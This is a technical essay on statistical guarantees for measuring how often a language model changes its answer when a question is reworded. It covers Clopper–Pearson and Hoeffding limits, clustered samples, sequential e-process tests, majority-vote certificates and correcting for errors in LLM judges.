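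1. Markov's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative. The chance that it reaches t is at most its average divided by t. For example, if the average wait for a bus is 5 minutes, at most a tenth of waits can reach 50 minutes.
2. S can be negative, so apply Markov's inequality to e^(λS) instead, for some positive number λ. This gives a chance of at most e^(−λnε) times the average of e^(λS).
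3. Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(λS) is the product of the averages of the n factors e^(λ(p − Xᵢ)).
4. Each of those averages is at most e^(λ²/8). Its logarithm starts at zero with zero slope, and its second derivative has the form x(1 − x), which is never more than 1/4.
5. The chance is therefore at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

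Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to α gives ε = √(ln(1/α) / (2n)), which the tester adds to the observed share of changed answers to get an upper limit. For 300 draws and 95% confidence, ε is 7.1 percentage points, so the limit is 9.1% if 6 answers change and 7.1% if none do. The corresponding Clopper–Pearson limits are 3.9% and 1.0%. *Concentration Inequalities* (Sutherland, 2025) gives the full proof.

Step 4 causes most of the gap. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a fair coin but only 0.0099 for an event with a 1% chance. Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for the fair coin, so it is loose for rare events. If the true rate is 2%, it only bounds the chance of no changes in 300 draws at 79%. The actual chance is 0.2%, so Clopper–Pearson easily rules out a 2% rate.

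When no answers change, the relative gap also grows with the sample size, because Clopper–Pearson's limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n and Hoeffding's in proportion to 1/√n. Establishing a 1% limit then takes 299 draws with Clopper–Pearson and 14,979 with Hoeffding. The limits are much closer when about half the answers change. For 150 changes in 300 draws, they are about 55% with Clopper–Pearson and 57% with Hoeffding.

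Scott and Zimmer (2014) note in *Hoeffding's Inequality* that some related bounds use the variance and are tighter, but the variance depends on the unknown rate. Clopper–Pearson avoids this problem by testing each possible rate using probabilities calculated from that rate.

Hoeffding's inequality offers little advantage when the data are counts of changed answers. It is useful when the results are scores between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between two lists of recommended brands, because Clopper–Pearson only handles yes-or-no results. It also holds when the probability of change differs between draws, and it then bounds the average probability.

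### Approximations that fail when changes are rare

Many evaluations of language models use a simpler formula based on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The one-sided 95% upper limit is q + 1.645 × √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the observed share of changed answers. If none of the n answers change, q and the limit are both zero, whether n is 300 or 3. A limit of zero implies that the model never changes its answer, which a unanimous sample can't prove.

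The bootstrap has the same problem. It draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much the share varies among them. If none of the observed answers changed, none of the resampled ones will either.

| Method | Limit for 0 of 300 | Limit for 6 of 300 | False limits if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | 9.1% | none |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1.0% | 3.9% | none |
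| Wilson | 0.9% | 3.8% | none |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Bootstrap | 0% | 3.3% | 22% |

If the true rate is 0.5%, 300 draws have a 22% chance of containing no changes. At a true rate of 0.1%, the normal approximation and the bootstrap would give a false limit 74% of the time.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation, computed from 100 questions, contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This figure averages over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it understates the problem for rare events.

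Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. This is reasonable for error bars on a benchmark, but a certificate needs a guaranteed minimum confidence level, and Wilson's method doesn't always reach it. With no changes in 300 draws, the Wilson upper limit on the rate of change is 0.89%. If the true rate is just above that, the limit is false 6.8% of the time.

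The choice matters less for the Bayesian method. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, its upper limit for 6 changes comes from a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 295, which is almost the same calculation as Clopper–Pearson. The difference in width that Bowyer and colleagues object to mostly disappears for an upper limit on a rare event.

### An average over many questions

The limit above covers one question. A company may instead want to know how often its model changes its answer across all the questions its customers ask. The simplest valid design is to draw 300 questions at random from the company's records and generate one variant of each. Every draw then has the same probability of a change, which is the average inconsistency rate over the recorded questions. The draws are also independent, so Clopper–Pearson applies, and 6 changes again give a limit of 3.9%.

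The company can't tell from that limit how the changes are distributed across questions. With an average rate of 10%, every question could have a 10% rate, or the answer to one question in ten could change on every variant while the other answers never change. A customer who gets an odd answer can probably get the usual one by rewording the question in the first case, but rewording never helps in the second.

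Suppose a model changes its answer either on 10% of the variants of every question, or on all variants of 10% of questions and none of the rest. Testing one random variant per question can't distinguish these cases, because the answer changes with probability 10% in both. Testing two independently drawn variants per question can, because the answer changes on both for 1% of questions in the first case and 10% in the second.

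### Several variants of each question

Writing questions and setting reference answers takes more work than producing extra variants, so a tester might prefer 100 questions with 10 variants each. The resulting 1,000 answers usually carry less information about the average than answers to 1,000 separate questions would, because if the answer changes on the first five variants of a question, it will probably change on the sixth too.

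The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between groups. Here each question is a group. If the answer to every question changes on 10% of its variants, ρ is 0. If the answer to one question in ten changes on every variant and the rest never change, ρ is 1. If the answers to 2 questions in 11 change on 55% of their variants and the rest never change, ρ is 0.5. The average rate of change is 10% in all three cases.

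Each question has m variants, so each answer is correlated with m − 1 others. If that correlation is ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent answers. The survey statistician Leslie Kish named this factor the design effect in 1965. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 100 questions with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the average of the 1,000 answers is about as precise as the average of 182 independent ones.

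More variants don't help much. With 100 variants per question, the effective sample size rises only to 198, and it cannot exceed 200 without more questions. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a similar limit for correlated human ratings.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, this correlation reduced the effective sample size from 2,400 to 407.

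The correlation must be that of the event in the certificate. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer as 340 survey respondents, ten times each, and found correlations between 0.60 and 0.98 depending on the model and the survey item. These correlations between answers are high because different respondents consistently get different answers. The occasional departures from a respondent's usual answer could still occur at random, and the correlation of changes would then be close to zero.

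Noonan (2026) found in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that 1,000 rows of data, grouped by document, were equivalent to 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile.

### Guarantees for grouped samples

Noonan also warns that the effective sample size matches only the variance, and only approximately, and can't simply replace the real sample size in a guarantee. The problem is clearest when none of the 1,000 answers change. Treating them as independent gives a limit of 0.30%, and using an effective size of 182 gives 1.6%. But with no changes, the data contain no information about how correlated changes are, so the tester has no basis for assuming a correlation of 0.5.

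If the correlation could be as high as 1, each question counts as a single draw, and the limit for 100 questions is about 3.0%. Only this one of the three limits is safe without further assumptions. If the answers to 2.9% of all questions always changed and the rest never did, a sample of 100 questions would miss every unstable one about 5% of the time, however many variants the tester used.

When some answers do change, there are several ways to keep the guarantee:

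- The tester can pick one variant per question in advance and apply Clopper–Pearson to those 100 answers. This wastes the other 900, at least for the certificate.
- The tester can count a question as changed if any of its ten variants changed. The resulting limit also covers the average rate, which can't be higher than the share of questions with at least one change. This works well if changes are concentrated in a few questions. It is nearly useless if every question has a 10% rate, because about 65% of the questions would then show at least one change.
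- The tester can compute the share of changes for each question and apply Hoeffding to the 100 shares. This uses all the data but adds 12.2 percentage points.

A more common method is the clustered standard error, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for benchmarks with groups of related questions. It adjusts the normal approximation using the correlations in the data. If the answers within each group always agree, it treats each group as one observation. If they are unrelated, it makes no adjustment.

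This is better than ignoring the groups, but it still gives a margin of zero when nothing changes. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow for small samples. Their Bayesian model, which draws each group's rate from a beta distribution, had the right coverage. However, they generated the test data from that same model, and real inconsistency rates may not follow a beta distribution.

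### What sampling the questions adds

The correlation matters only if the 100 questions represent a larger collection. If the company cares only about those 100, such as the entries in a published FAQ, each question's rate is a fixed number. The only remaining randomness comes from the choice of variants and the model's responses, and all 1,000 draws are independent.

In that case the 0.30% limit is correct for the average rate over the list, even if the questions have different rates. For a given average, the chance of seeing no changes is greatest when all the rates are equal, as the formula assumes.

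The same 1,000 unanimous answers therefore support a limit of 0.30% for the listed questions and about 3.0% for the population they came from. The second limit also requires the tester to have drawn the questions at random from a defined population. A hand-assembled benchmark doesn't meet this requirement, so a certificate based on one should cover only the questions in it.

Even a valid limit for the population applies only to a new question picked at random, not to one the tester picks because of its results. If the model's answer to one of the 100 questions changed on eight of its ten variants, a 5% limit on the average rate of change doesn't bound the rate for that question.

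### A separate limit for every question

A company may want a limit for each question instead of an average. It could draw 300 variants of each of 100 questions and compute 100 limits at the 95% level. But each limit has up to a 5% chance of being false, so up to five could be false on average. If every limit had the full 5% risk and the samples were independent, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one was false.

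The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of claims. It relies on the union bound. Harvey (2020) states this bound for two events in *Machine Learning Theory*: the chance that at least one happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. The bound holds for any number of events, whether or not they are independent. If each of the 100 limits has a 0.05% risk of being false, the chance that any of them is false is at most 5%.

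For a question with no changes in 300 draws, the corrected limit is 1 − 0.0005^(1/300), or 2.5% instead of 1.0%. The tester would need 757 draws per question to bring it back to 1.0%. The limit grows slowly with the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and 300 draws each, it is 3.2%.

The correction also protects against selective reporting. A tester who computes 100 uncorrected limits and publishes only the lowest will tend to pick questions whose limits were low by chance. The corrected limits hold for all 100 questions at once with 95% confidence, so any selection from them holds with at least that confidence.

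One kind of claim about the whole list needs no correction. Suppose the tester decides in advance to certify that every question has a rate of at most 1% if all 30,000 answers agree, and to certify nothing otherwise. If any question had a rate above 1%, its 300 draws would all agree less than 5% of the time, so the chance of a false certificate is below 5%. This test is hard to pass, because even if every question had a rate of 0.01%, all 30,000 answers would agree only about 5% of the time.

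## Sequential tests and stopping early

A Clopper–Pearson limit requires the tester to fix the number of draws in advance, which is inconvenient. A tester will want to draw more after finding one change in 59 answers, or to stop early after seeing 400 straight agreements in a planned 1,000 draws. *Anytime-valid* methods allow both, because their guarantee holds at every sample size simultaneously.

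### What goes wrong when a tester keeps looking

Suppose the true inconsistency rate for the shirt problem is exactly 5%, and a tester wants to certify that it is below 5%. If the tester draws 59 variants and issues the certificate only when no answer changes, the tester will issue a false certificate 4.8% of the time, which is within the accepted 5% error rate.

If one answer does change, the tester continues to 93 draws, where a fixed plan tolerates one change. After a second change the tester continues to 124 draws, and so on. Each plan is valid by itself, but the tester uses whichever succeeds first, so the chance of a false certificate keeps growing, reaching 7.5% by draw 93 and about 15% by draw 300. A tester who could keep drawing indefinitely would be certain to get a false certificate eventually, because the number of changes sometimes falls far enough below its average by chance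 to pass.

The problem exists even if the first 59 answers all agree and the tester stops there. The confidence level describes the whole procedure, including what the tester would have done with different results. If the tester would have continued to 93 answers if one had changed, the procedure had a 7.5% risk.

The same mistake is common in online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a product and check the results daily. According to Spotify's glossary entry *peeking problem*, checking the results five times at a 5% error level produces a false positive about 14% of the time. *Peeking at A/B tests* (2017) reports that continuous checking over 10,000 samples can multiply the false positive rate by five to ten.

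One remedy is to schedule the looks in advance, which a fully sequential test doesn't require, and divide the risk between them. UBC Statistics' *Principled Peeking in A/B Testing* calls this a group sequential design. With two looks at a 2.5% risk each, the tester could certify a change rate below 5% after 72 draws with no changes, or after 110 draws with at most one.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test during the Second World War. It compares two possible values of the unknown rate, here 5% and 1%, by tracking how many times more probable the results are under 1% than under 5%. This *likelihood ratio* starts at 1.

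An agreement has probability 0.99 if the rate of changed answers is 1% and 0.95 if it is 5%, so each agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio of 1% to 5% by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A change has probability 0.01 or 0.05, so each change divides the ratio by 5. For a 95% certificate, the tester stops and rejects the 5% rate once the ratio reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the accepted risk of 0.05.

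Adding logarithms is easier. Each agreement adds ln(0.99/0.95) = 0.0412, each change subtracts ln 5 = 1.609, and the threshold is ln 20 = 2.996. Reaching the threshold therefore takes 73 agreements in a row, and each change raises the number of agreements needed by about 39.

| Changes so far | Draws needed, fixed plan | Draws needed, Wald's test | False certificates by then, fixed plans in turn | False certificates by then, Wald's test |
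|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 93 | 113 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 124 | 153 | 9.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 153 | 193 | 10.6% | 4.5% |

The last two columns assume a true rate of 5%. The test in the first row needs 14 extra draws because it allows the tester to continue after a change. With Wald's test, the chance of a false certificate levels off at about 4.9% however long the tester continues.

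If the true rate of changed answers is 1%, a plan of 59 draws that allows no changes fails 45% of the time, leaving the tester without a certificate. Wald's test finishes at draw 73 in 48% of runs and by draw 193 in 90%, averaging about 122 draws. A fixed plan that succeeds 96% of the time needs 181 draws and allows four changes.

Wald's test also has a lower threshold for giving up. If the tester sets it at 1/20, three changes in the first 47 draws end the test, and a model with a true rate of 1% fails this way at most 5% of the time. Giving up can't produce a false certificate, so the tester may also give up for any other reason, such as running out of money.

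The choice of 1% as the alternative affects how long the test takes, but not its validity. If the true rate is above about 2.5%, the changes outweigh the agreements and the ratio tends to fall. At a true rate of 3%, about half of all runs never reach the threshold, even though the rate is below 5%. A tester who expects a rate near 3% should use 3% as the alternative. The test then needs 144 agreements if there are no changes, but each change adds only about 25 to that number.

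### Why the threshold is 20

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such tests through betting. A player starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis that the inconsistency rate is 5% or more. Each agreement multiplies the player's money by 0.99/0.95, and each change divides it by 5, so the amount always equals Wald's ratio.

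If the rate is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (1/5) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, so the game is fair. If the rate is 10%, the average multiplier is about 0.96 and the player tends to lose money. The test therefore covers every rate of 5% or more, although 5% is the only one of these rates used in Wald's ratio.

Wealth in such a game is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the hypothesis is true, its expected value when the tester stops is at most 1, for any stopping rule that uses only the answers so far.

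Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true, the chance that such a process ever reaches a level c is at most 1/c. The argument for c = 20 is short:

1. Let the player stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, or after N draws if it never does.
2. Given everything that has happened so far, the next bet multiplies the wealth by at most 1 on average. After the player stops, the wealth stays the same. The expected final wealth is therefore at most 1.
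3. The final wealth is at least 20 in every run that reached 20, and at least zero in the others. The expected final wealth is therefore at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20.
4. That chance is therefore at most 1/20. This is true for every N, so it is also true with no limit on the number of draws.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this controls the error rate under any stopping rule, without committing to a sample size. If the wealth reaches 20 and later falls to 8, the rejection still stands, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20.

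The tester can't use that peak as the starting wealth for a new experiment. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) notes that the inequality covers stopping or continuing the same experiment, but doesn't by itself permit a change to the later experiment. Suppose the wealth peaks at 12 and falls to 4, and the tester then runs a new experiment to add evidence on the same hypothesis. The new bets must start from 4, because starting from 12 would ignore the losses since the peak.

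Step 2 requires only that, under the hypothesis, the next answer has at least a 5% chance of changing, whatever happened before, so the draws don't have to be fully independent. This gives e-processes an advantage with generators that adapt to earlier answers. The player can also adjust the bet size based on past results, as long as each bet is fixed before the next answer arrives.

### From a test to a running limit

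The test above only checks whether the rate is below 5%. To get an upper limit that updates after every draw, the tester can run a separate test for every possible rate and use the highest rate not yet rejected as the limit. Statisticians call this *inversion*, and the resulting series of limits is a *confidence sequence*.

The guarantee carries over because one of those tests is for the true rate. The limit can be too low only if that test has rejected, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever does is at most 5%. Running many tests requires no correction, since rejecting any other rate does not make the limit false.

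For the shirt problem, let the test of each rate r use r/5 as its alternative, so that the test for 5% is the one above. After n draws with x changes, the limit is

U = (g − 1) / (g − 1/5), where g = exp((ln 20 + x ln 5) / (n − x)).

If none of 300 answers change, U is 1.2%, compared with 1.0% for Clopper–Pearson. If 6 change, U is 5.2%, compared with 3.9%. All the limits in the sequence hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the tester can report the lowest one so far. A single late change therefore can't raise the reported limit, although it can raise the Clopper–Pearson limit.

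The alternative r/5 suits a model that rarely changes its answer. Using r/2 lowers the limit for 6 changes to 4.7% but raises the limit for no changes to 2.0%. A tester who doesn't know how often the model will change its answer can split the starting dollar between several bets, since the total is still an e-process. If the dollar is split evenly between two bets, the total is at least 20 once either bet has multiplied its stake by 40.

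### Confidence sequences for a question bank

Two recent methods use confidence sequences to estimate a model's score on a large set of questions without grading every answer. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a fixed pool of questions and an easily computed guess at the target model's error on each one. It then picks questions to grade one at a time, and is more likely to pick those where the guess seems less reliable.

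That preference would normally bias the result. To remove the bias, the method estimates the average error from the known grades and the guesses for all ungraded questions. It then grades one more question and adds a correction, which is the true error minus the guess, divided by the pool size times the probability of choosing that question. For example, suppose the pool has 1,000 questions, the guess was 0.2, the true error is 1 and the question had a 1 in 500 chance of selection. The correction is 0.8 / (1,000 × 1/500) = 0.4. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to questions that are rarely chosen, so the estimate is right on average whichever questions are more likely to be chosen. An e-process for each possible score then bets on these estimates.

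In the experiments, models of 7 or 8 billion parameters helped evaluate four larger ones. Grading stopped when the 95% interval was 5 percentage points wide. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a pool of 115,700 questions, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 graded answers, 60% fewer than the 8,144 needed by a standard betting method that picked questions uniformly. On two text classification tasks, it needed 54% and 62% fewer.

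A large part of this saving came from never grading a question twice and keeping every known grade in the estimate, not from the small models. A version of CELEUS with only these two features, using no guesses and uniform selection, saved between 37% and 46%.

CELEUS reduces the number of grades needed, which are expensive if people have to provide them. It still has to run the target model on every question in the pool, because its selection rule uses the model's outputs. For a consistency certificate, running the target model is often the main expense, and judging agreement may be as simple as comparing two numbers. In that case, CELEUS would save very little.

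CELEUS also shows that a method can have a higher error rate than it claims if it selects its data adaptively without accounting for it. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, groups questions using the grades it has already collected, but its proof assumes fixed groups. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true score 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

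Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on the same questions to predict which questions a new model will get right. They compare two kinds of e-process. One is a likelihood ratio between the predicted results and the closest set of results that would give the score being tested. For a single yes-or-no rate, this ratio reduces to Wald's. The other is a betting e-process that uses a corrected estimate similar to the one in CELEUS.

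The likelihood ratio works better when the predictions are accurate, but it loses power quickly when they are wrong. The betting version is less sensitive to poor predictions, which make its estimate noisier but don't bias it. But a question with a tiny chance of selection could produce an enormous correction, so the method must keep all its bets small.

Hsu and Shekhar tested several rules for choosing questions, using simulated models and banks of 500 questions. No rule was best everywhere, and uniform random selection was often competitive with the elaborate rules. Historical records helped least when the new model differed from the earlier ones. So I doubt testers should expect clever selection alone to produce savings as large as those of CELEUS.

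### Which guarantees apply

Both methods have valid proofs, but the experiments use approximate versions. The proofs require testing every possible score between 0 and 1, while the software tests only a grid, such as 200 evenly spaced values. The true score will usually fall between two grid values. If the software rejects one of them and keeps the other, it can end the interval at the value it kept and exclude the true score, even though no test rejected that score.

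Hsu and Shekhar state that their grid algorithm is a heuristic and not valid in general. CELEUS also used a grid in its experiments, but its appendix describes a conservative version that widens the interval enough to restore the guarantee. That version may need more grades, so the reported savings may not apply to it. The formula for U above avoids this problem because it gives the limit exactly.

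The methods also measure a score on a finite question bank rather than an inconsistency rate. A tester who grades the whole bank knows that score exactly, but a generator can always produce more variants, so some uncertainty about the inconsistency rate always remains.

A tester could turn the second problem into the first by generating 10,000 variants and treating them as the pool. CELEUS would then give an interval for the share of changed answers in that pool. To extend the interval to the variant distribution, CELEUS uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds about 1.5 percentage points on each side for a pool of this size, even if the tester has judged every answer. That margin is too wide for a certificate of 1%. The extension also requires the pool to be an independent sample from the distribution, and the target model and the guesses to be fixed in advance.

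### Certifying the most common answer

Other sequential methods certify which answer a model gives most often. They were designed for *self-consistency*, a technique that runs a model several times on the same prompt and takes a majority vote. Here "majority" usually means the most common answer, even if its share is below half.

The Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, introduced, determines when to stop collecting votes. Before each new run, it notes the current leader and the runner-up. It then places two bets:

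- The leader will come up rather than the runner-up. If neither does, the wealth stays the same.
- The leader will come up rather than any answer outside the top two. If the runner-up comes up, the wealth stays the same.

If the leader is really no more common than its opponent, neither bet makes money on average. The method stops and certifies the leader when the wealth from each bet reaches 1/ε, where ε is the accepted risk.

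The proof covers runs in which the leader is no more common than its opponent at every step. It doesn't strictly cover a run where the true favorite builds up wealth and then loses the lead, since the wealth passes to the new leader. This seems to matter little in practice. In simulations with the risk set at 5%, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) found false certificates at most 1.4% of the time (*CITE*).

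The number of runs needed depends mainly on the gap between the top two answers. If p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of runs as 2(p₁ + p₂) ln(1/ε) / (p₁ − p₂)². At 95% confidence (ε = 0.05), a 60–40 split takes about 150 runs and a 55–45 split about 600.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports an experiment on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with up to 100 runs per problem and a 10% risk. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 75 runs on average and got 62.2% of the problems right, the same as with all 100. A smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model used 87 runs on average and got only 36.8% right. The paper explains that voting reduces random variation but can't detect a systematic error.

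Ota and colleagues' own method, CITE, certifies that an answer the tester named in advance is more common than any other single answer. The named answer doesn't have to be more common than all the others combined, so CITE works better when a model gives many different rare answers. In one simulation of this kind, CITE issued a certificate within 512 samples in 93% of runs, while the Martingale Majority Certificate almost never did, even with 2,048. To rule out a common answer that hasn't appeared yet, CITE also bounds how probable an unseen answer could be.

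### Why a stable majority can hide frequent changes

A certificate for the most common answer gives little information about how often other answers appear. Suppose a model gives A on 60% of runs and B on 40%. After about 150 runs, the Martingale Majority Certificate will usually confirm that A is the most common answer. But if A is the reference answer, the inconsistency rate is 40%, and collecting more votes doesn't lower it. CITE can certify an answer with only a 30% share if each of the others is rare, so the inconsistency rate can be even higher.

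Repeating one prompt also doesn't show how the model answers other wordings. If a model always answers 3 to half the wordings of the shirt problem and always answers 4 to the rest, repeatedly sampling any one wording quickly produces a certificate for that wording's answer, although the inconsistency rate is 50%.

A tester can instead apply either method to random variants, drawing a new one for each run. The tester can then use the certified answer as the reference answer for a fresh batch of draws.

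## Errors in judging whether answers agree

The bounds in the last two sections assume that the judge is always correct. In practice, a judge sometimes counts an answer that agrees with the reference answer as changed (a *false alarm*) or counts a changed answer as agreeing (a *missed change*). False alarms make the target model look less consistent than it is, which is safe because it only raises the certified limit. Missed changes can push the limit below the true rate of changed answers, and extra draws don't correct this error.

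### Four ways to compare two answers

Exact matching accepts an answer only if its text is identical to the reference answer. An entailment classifier is a model that estimates whether one text implies another, and a judge can accept two answers if each implies the other. An embedding judge accepts two answers if an embedding model gives them a high enough similarity score. A language-model judge reads the question and both answers and returns a verdict. All four can fail in both directions:

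| Judge | False alarm | Missed change |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | "Poland" and "The early Polish state" | "B" and "B", when the variant lists the options in a new order |
| Entailment classifier | "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris" | "Take one tablet with food" and "Take one tablet" |
| Embedding similarity | "3" and a long explanation that ends in 3 | "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" |
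| Language-model judge | A correct answer in unusual words | "5 mg" and "5 mg per kilogram" |

The Polish example comes from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), where the two answers mean the same thing but share no words. A looser matching rule misses fewer such agreements but can count different answers as the same. *CLEV* (2025) accepts any response that contains the reference answer, because models tend to reply in full sentences. Under that rule, a reply of "13 bolts" would match a reference answer of "3".

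*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) measured errors in judging agreement on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment classifiers gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths. An embedding model gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. A threshold strict enough to reject those pairs would probably also reject many harmless rewordings. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also found only a moderate correlation (0.417) between embedding similarity and people's ratings of shared meaning.

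The missed change in the entailment row can come from how a judge combines the entailment probabilities for the two directions. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*, multiply the two probabilities and take the square root. "Take one tablet with food" implies "Take one tablet", but not the reverse. If the classifier gives 0.98 one way and 0.30 the other, the combined score is 0.54, which passes a threshold of 0.5. Requiring each direction to pass the threshold separately would catch the change.

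Wullschleger and colleagues tested entailment classifiers, embeddings, language models and simple measures of text overlap on medical terms with known synonyms. Embeddings separated similar but distinct concepts poorly. Language models did well but were expensive to run, because the study's agreement measure also requires comparing unrelated answers. A certificate with a fixed reference answer needs only one comparison per variant, so expense is a weaker objection to using language models here.

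Language-model judges are usually the most practical option for long answers, but their errors depend on the model and its instructions. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a small judge was usually stricter than a much larger one and rejected some less obvious rewordings. *CorpusQA* (2026) instructs its judge to accept the same value in different notations. This is right for 0.5 and 1/2, but a judge could misapply the instruction to the two doses in the table.

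### Refusals and unreadable formats

The tester also has to decide how to treat outputs that are not ordinary answers. Suppose 300 variants produce 6 different answers, 9 refusals and 12 correct answers in a format the company's software can't read.

| Scoring rule | Count | 95% limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only different answers count | 6 of 300 | 3.9% | Variants that get a different answer |
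| The tester leaves out refusals | 6 of 291 | 4.0% | Different answers among the variants that the model answers |
| Refusals count as changes | 15 of 300 | 7.6% | Variants that don't get the reference answer |
| Refusals and unreadable formats count | 27 of 300 | 12.2% | Variants that don't get a usable reference answer |

All four limits are valid, but they bound different events, so the tester must choose the rule before seeing the results. Under the first rule, a model that refuses every reworded question counts as perfectly consistent. Chaudhary and colleagues used such a rule in their bias certificates and note that GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama sometimes counted as unbiased only because they refused. *Robusto-2* (2026), a driving benchmark, follows the second rule. Its judge first checks whether two answers address the same thing, and sets the pair aside if one is an abstention.

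The judge may also refuse or return something unreadable. *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of 25 language-model judges, reports these failures separately. In a certificate, the safe choice is to count them as changes.

### What an uncorrected certificate bounds

The Clopper–Pearson method bounds the probability of the event the tester counts. If the tester relies on a judge to flag answers, an uncorrected certificate bounds the probability that the judge flags an answer.

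Let q be the inconsistency rate, a the share of agreeing answers that the judge flags, and b the share of changed answers that it misses. The judge flags an answer either because the answer changed and the judge noticed, with probability q(1 − b), or because the answer agreed and the judge raised a false alarm, with probability (1 − q)a. The observed rate r is therefore

r = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

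Suppose a judge wrongly flags a = 1% of unchanged answers and misses b = 10% of changed ones. If the target model never changes its answer, the judge flags 1% of answers, so a tester with a large sample can't expect an upper limit below 1%. If the model changes 20% of its answers, the judge flags only 18.8%, and with enough draws the nominal 95% limit will almost certainly fall below the true rate. The two errors cancel when the true rate q equals a/(a + b), which is 9.1% for this judge. The uncorrected limit is conservative below that rate and too optimistic above it.

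*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that raw judge scores produce too many false positives in significance tests. For many measures of agreement, the risk of false positives was highest when the judge and humans agreed "almost perfectly".

### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the equation for q gives

q = (r − a) / (1 − a − b).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The correction requires a + b to be below 1, which means the judge flags changed answers more often than agreeing ones.

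Because q increases with r, putting the upper limit on r into the formula gives an upper limit on q. In the running example, 6 flagged answers in 300 give a limit of 3.9% on r. With a = 1% and b = 10%, the limit on q is (3.9% − 1%) / 0.89, or about 3.3%. The confidence level is still 95%, because the formula adds no uncertainty when a and b are known. If the judge missed 10% of changes but never raised a false alarm, the limit would be 4.3%.

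### Estimating the error rates from human labels

The tester can only estimate a and b, by comparing the judge's decisions with people's on a labelled sample. For example, the judge might flag 10 of 1,000 answers that people think agree, and miss 10 of 100 that people think changed.

Each estimate needs a limit in the direction that makes q larger: an upper limit on r, a lower limit on a and an upper limit on b. If all three limits are true, then

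q ≤ (upper limit on r − lower limit on a) / (1 − lower limit on a − upper limit on b).

By the union bound, the tester can divide the 5% allowance among the three limits in advance:

| Quantity | Data | Share of the 5% | Clopper–Pearson limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged answers, r | 6 of 300 | 3% | at most 4.2% |
| False alarms, a | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | at least 0.4% |
| Missed changes, b | 10 of 100 | 1% | at most 19.1% |

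The result is (4.2% − 0.4%) / (1 − 0.004 − 0.191), or about 4.7%. Uncertainty about the judge more than cancels the gain from the correction. The tester could also skip the 1,000 agreeing answers, assume only that a is at least zero, and split the allowance 4% to 1%. That gives 5.0%, which is not much worse and requires far less labelling.

In this example, having people judge the 300 answers directly would be better, since it gives 3.9% with no correction. A judge becomes useful when it can process far more answers than people can, but the labelled sample still restricts how low the limit can go. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the tester has unlimited judged answers but the same labelled sample. With the 5% split evenly between a and b, the limit is about 2.8%. If people spent the same effort judging 1,100 fresh variants and found 22 changes, the limit would also be about 2.8%.

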